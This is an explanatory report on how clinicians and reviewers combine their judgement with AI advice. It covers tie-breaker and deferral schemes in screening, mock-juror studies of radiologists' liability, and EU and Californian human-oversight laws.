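| Who settles the disagreement | Correct of the 21 where the AI was right | Correct of the 13 where the AI was wrong | Total correct of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, judging alone | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
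| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The gain therefore came from reducing underreliance. People who saw advice that contradicted their own answer rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, but also 66% of the time when it was right. Tie-breakers went against the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, presumably because those cases were hard for people too. On these averages, the rule did no better than the AI alone, although a human approved every decision.

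The rule also had an advantage in the comparison because it used an extra person in 20% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would give people who receive AI advice the same amount of help from a colleague. In at least three of the datasets, people had committed to an answer before they received advice, which may be why so many kept their answer. Nobody in the study worked as a tie-breaker. In a clinic, a tie-breaker might see which answer came from the AI and defer to it or dismiss it for that reason.

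How well the rule works depends on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, the rule did worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker was from the least accurate third of participants, and clearly better when the tie-breaker was from the most accurate third. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior specialists for the disagreements. The rule also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

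A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), examines shared mistakes mathematically. It finds that the rule can beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people when the AI is about as accurate as the people and makes different mistakes. If the AI's decisions closely match people's, the rule can't beat both. The paper cites research in which people's decisions resembled other people's more than an AI's, which is an argument for using an AI in place of a second human reader.

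Some rules combine the two judgements in a weighted score instead of calling in a tie-breaker. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026) describes a test on 100 cases in which the AI's probability counted for 70% of the final score and a junior clinician's confidence for 30%. For senior clinicians, the weights were equal. If a score above 50% means an abnormality, a junior can change the outcome only when the AI's probability is between about 29% and 71%. Outside that range, the junior can't overrule the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

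### Dividing the cases

An AI that handles some cases alone needs a way to choose which ones to *defer*, or hand over to a person. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) presents a method that defers patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. In detecting fluid around the lungs, it performed as well as an earlier deferral method but handed over 36% of patients instead of 69%.

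CoDoC, a system that works with an existing AI without retraining it, is the best-known example in screening. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it in a preprint, and the final version was published in July 2023. CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis in past cases. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, with a setting for how much a missed cancer matters compared with a false alarm. It then hands cases to clinicians when the AI's score falls in the range where clinicians do better. Because cancers are rare, the estimate for any single score is unreliable, so CoDoC also uses cases with similar scores.

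The main test used old records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The researchers counted the lower specificity in the middle row as equivalent to that of double reading because they had allowed a margin of five percentage points. But on these figures, CoDoC would find about 14 more cancers and call back about 250 more healthy women, or 18 for each additional cancer. The setting in the bottom row is more impressive because it reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women without missing more cancers, and cut radiologists' readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. With this setting, no radiologist would look at roughly two-thirds of the scans.

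Deferral can help only if clinicians do better than the AI on cases that the AI's confidence score can identify. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. The deferral system gained almost nothing with the two most accurate programs, even when the researchers trained it on the same cases they tested it on.

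All these results come from simulations, which assume that radiologists would read the scans handed over to them as they did in the past, when those scans were mixed with many easy ones. A radiologist who gets only the difficult scans might pay closer attention or tire sooner.

Later work has reported similar savings. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary, discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Sending only high-risk scans for further reading could cut radiologists' work by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Removing one of two readers from every scan saves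 only 50%, so a 70% cut would leave many scans with no human reader, whereas MASAI kept at least one radiologist for every scan.

### What the arrangements cost

Committing to a reading before seeing the AI's answer may take little extra time. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they answered before or after seeing it. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the study could have missed a real difference. A few extra seconds would also matter more in screening, where many readings take less than half a minute.

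Breaking ties would take less work in screening than in the ten datasets, because most scans are clearly normal. In the screening example, the AI flagged about 10% of healthy women. If a radiologist working separately flagged 1.5%, they would disagree on about 1,100 of 10,000 scans. Radiologists would then do about 11,100 readings in total, compared with at least 20,000 for double reading. Most of the disagreements would be false alarms from the AI, so the tie-breaker would need to dismiss nearly all of them without missing the few cancers.

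Letting the AI clear scans without a radiologist's review saves the most time, but it gives the clinic little chance of noticing the AI's mistakes. In the screening example, radiologists who checked a random tenth of the cleared scans would read about 895 scans and, on average, see fewer than one of the six cancers the AI had missed.

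## How do liability and law affect the decision to overrule an AI?

A radiologist who fears being sued has a reason to act on an AI's warnings even when she doubts them, but much less reason to accept its judgment that a scan is normal. European and Californian laws require a person to oversee certain AI decisions, but someone with the power to overrule an AI may not notice when she should.

Suppose AI software marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist dismisses it, and the patient turns out to have cancer. The patient's lawyer can show that the software marked the right place and that the radiologist saw the mark. If the software had marked nothing, the radiologist could argue that a very accurate program missed the cancer too. That might persuade a jury that she took reasonable care, but it would not necessarily make anyone else liable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a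 2025 review, notes that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, has also studied how the public judges radiologists who miss something. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, he and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Different groups read different accounts of what the AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)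 gives the results for the brain bleed.

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |

The *false omission rate* is the share of an AI's all-clears that are wrong, such as 1 in 1,500 in the earlier screening example.

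The share of jurors who held the radiologist liable rose by almost 20 percentage points when she contradicted a correct AI. It fell by only about six points when she agreed with a wrong one, and with fewer than 300 people in each group, that difference could be chance. So there is good evidence that jurors punish a doctor for dismissing a correct warning, but little evidence that they excuse her for accepting a false all-clear, unless they know the AI's error rate.

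Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. In his experiments, mock jurors were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted the AI if they knew how often it made mistakes. His explanation fits less well when the radiologist and the AI both missed a bleed. Jurors who learned that the AI rarely missed bleeds may have concluded that this one was unusually hard to see.

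A second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of reading matters. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered irreversible brain damage.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient in a version of the case where the radiologist read the scan once, knowing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in a version where he read it first without the AI and then again with its result, reaching the same conclusion both times. One sentence in the article reverses this result, but the counts are clear. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference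 is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist dismissed the same correct warning, but jurors may have given him credit for taking more care. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability. Patients may face a trade-off too, because reading first without the AI can prevent omission errors, but the veterinary radiologists who did so rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed. By having radiologists read first without the AI, a clinic could therefore make them more likely to dismiss correct warnings, while also making those decisions easier to defend. Nobody knows yet whether a double reading also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

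### When following the AI harms the patient

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, compared how much people blame physicians for following and for rejecting an AI's treatment advice. They surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7.

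In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts often let a jury decide whether a doctor was negligent.

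| | Standard dose advised and given | Standard dose advised, large dose given | Large dose advised and given | Large dose advised, standard dose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

In the 2020 study, people gave the highest ratings for reasonableness to the two decisions where the physician followed advice that was wrong for the patient. They gave lower ratings to physicians who rejected correct advice, although the harm was the same.

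Physicians scored higher when they followed the AI's advice than when they gave the same dose against it. In 2020, a physician who gave the large dose scored 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had not, a difference of about 1.2 points. The difference for the standard dose was the same. In 2023, Tacconelli and colleagues found the same overall pattern among American adults, but the difference was only about 0.4 points. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed.

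Averaged over the two doses, the German physicians rated following the AI about 0.5 points higher than not following it, and the German adults rated it about 0.2 points higher. Experts may therefore reward deference to AI at least as much as lay people do, although these physicians came from four academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts whom courts appoint.

### Is it safer for the doctor to defer?

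A doctor's legal risk depends on more than how people judge her after something goes wrong. Tobia and colleagues separate it into two parts:

Chance of liability = chance of harm × chance of blame if harm occurs

To illustrate with the brain-bleed percentages, suppose that when a patient is harmed, jurors would blame the doctor 50% of the time if she followed an AI and 75% of the time if she overruled it. The AI recommends a treatment with a 10% chance of harming the patient, and the doctor knows of one with an 8% chance. Her risk of liability is 5% if she follows the AI (0.10 × 0.50) and 6% if she overrules it (0.08 × 0.75), so the safer treatment for the patient carries more legal risk for the doctor.

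If her alternative had only a 5% chance of causing harm, her risk from overruling would fall to 3.75%, and her interests would match the patient's. With these figures, deference is legally safer only when overruling would reduce the chance of harm by less than a third, so a doctor who is confident that the AI is badly wrong still has a legal reason to overrule it.

The 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland cites a review in which most claims against radiologists concerned a missed or delayed tumour diagnosis, so in screening, dismissing an AI's flag carries more legal risk than acting on it. A radiologist could protect herself by calling back every woman the AI flagged, but nearly all of them would be healthy. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI's result stayed on file, which suggests that some of them respond to this pressure.

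The radiologist in the opening scene faced the opposite choice. If she had overruled the BI-RADS 2 and been wrong, the patient would have had an unnecessary biopsy. By accepting it, she risked a lawsuit over a missed cancer, and there is only weak evidence that the AI's agreement would protect her. Fear of liability gave her a reason to trust her own reading, so it does not explain why she deferred.

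These experiments are better evidence of which way blame shifts than of how much. Participants read a short summary online and heard no opposing experts, whose testimony might have changed their minds. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although the likely verdict affects the settlement. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study instead. The experiments also didn't test whether doctors treat patients differently because they expect jurors to reason this way.

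Hospitals could reduce the pressure to act on every flag by recording how often flags are wrong. In the screening example, a lawyer defending a radiologist could then point out that about 18 of every 19 flags were false alarms.

A more radical solution is no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. Holm and colleagues describe New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974 and covers injuries that are not an ordinary consequence of treatment, but does not let patients sue for damages. Such schemes can cost more, and critics argue that they weaken the deterrent against careless treatment. But they would reduce the legal advantage of deferring to an AI. The MASAI radiologists dismissed most of the AI's strongest warnings, but they worked in Sweden, which also has no-fault compensation. Radiologists may be less willing to do this in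 countries where patients sue.

### What the law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to supply these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

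These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The first delay was mainly because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

The requirement to enable someone to remain aware of automation bias is also modest. A manufacturer could supply a warning and an override button, and radiologists could still miss cancers its software left unmarked. In the dashboard experiment described earlier, a warning made people check more without significantly improving their choices. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before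 anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 14 sets no such rule for mammograms or shortlists of job applicants.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that this includes decisions about access to health services and that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who approved every recommendation without opening any applications would be unlikely to meet this standard.

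From 1 July 2027, California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will bar employers from disciplining or firing someone on the basis of an automated system alone. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate its output using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. The law does not cover hiring, although a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have. Another new Californian law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

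Requiring a reviewer to corroborate an AI's recommendation is more demanding than asking for approval. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software identifies an employee as chronically absent, but her file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer who has to look for evidence would probably find the record of her leave.

But corroborating each decision will not reveal an unfair pattern. Suppose ten men and ten women at a company are absent without permission equally often, and the software flags five of the men and nine of the women. A reviewer checks all 14 files and finds that every flag is accurate, yet the women were almost twice as likely as the men to face dismissal for the same conduct. The Act also forbids using these systems to break civil rights law, but someone would have to compare the two groups to discover the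 disparity.

### Will the reviewer catch the AI's errors?

Human oversight is a safeguard only if reviewers notice enough of the AI's errors, and the evidence is discouraging. Taib and colleagues' readers caught fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they used it than when they read without it, and people in the hiring experiments often followed unfair advice. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list three reasons oversight may fail: people rely too much on the system, lack time, or don't know enough to challenge it. They note that the AI Act's training rules partly address these problems. The 2026 amendments have since softened those rules.

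Regulators could measure whether human oversight works instead of assuming that it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses such empirical evaluations. A breast clinic could test oversight with the planted scans described earlier. A hiring test would need many applications that differ only in details such as gender, so that the employer could compare reviewers' decisions across groups.

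Even a reviewer who misses most of the AI's errors may be worth keeping. In the screening example, radiologists who performed like Taib's readers would still find some of the cancers that the AI cleared and would probably dismiss most of its false alarms. But human review does not always improve accuracy, since the used-car buyers would have done better to accept all the advice.

A person may also notice when a system breaks down altogether. A radiologist would quickly see that something was wrong if a new scanner caused the software to flag half of her patients.

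Accountability is one of two other arguments Corrêa and colleagues offer for human oversight. An AI can't compensate a patient or be deterred by a lawsuit, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. This is a good reason to hold a person or organisation responsible, but not necessarily the reviewer. Under ordinary negligence principles, Holm and colleagues' junior doctor could be liable if a specialist would have made the right decision, even though her department told her to consult the AI and gave her little time to question it. Suing her would not help the next doctor spot the error. The hospital and the developer have more control over how the system works and how much time doctors have to check it.

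They also argue that people can show empathy and take account of circumstances. A teacher may learn that a student is failing because of an undiagnosed learning disability, and arrange support instead of just recording a low mark. In radiology, a doctor might know that the dense area on a mammogram is exactly where a surgeon operated last year, but software that analyses only the image would not have that information.
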